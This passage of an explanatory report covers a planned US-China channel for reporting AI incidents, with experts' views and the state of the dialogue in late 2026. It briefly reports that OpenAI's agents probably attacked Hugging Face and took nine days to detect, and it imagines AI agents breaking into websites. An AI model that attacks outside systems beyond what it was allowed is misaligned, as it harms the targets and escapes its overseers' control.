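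VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several American experts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that one government might notify the other when an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A quick explanation could keep a government from mistaking such an accident for a deliberate attack. The channel would therefore make the race less likely to cause a war, but would not slow it.

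Even for that purpose, a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could have said nothing useful in that time. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them. Such reporting would also help a later agreement on limits, because each government would learn more about what its own companies were doing.

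An agreement on limits still looks distant. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results might be about as much as relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of the technology. The remarks Sputnik quoted do not mention a completed meeting,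 and neither government is known to have accepted any limit on its own AI development through the dialogue.
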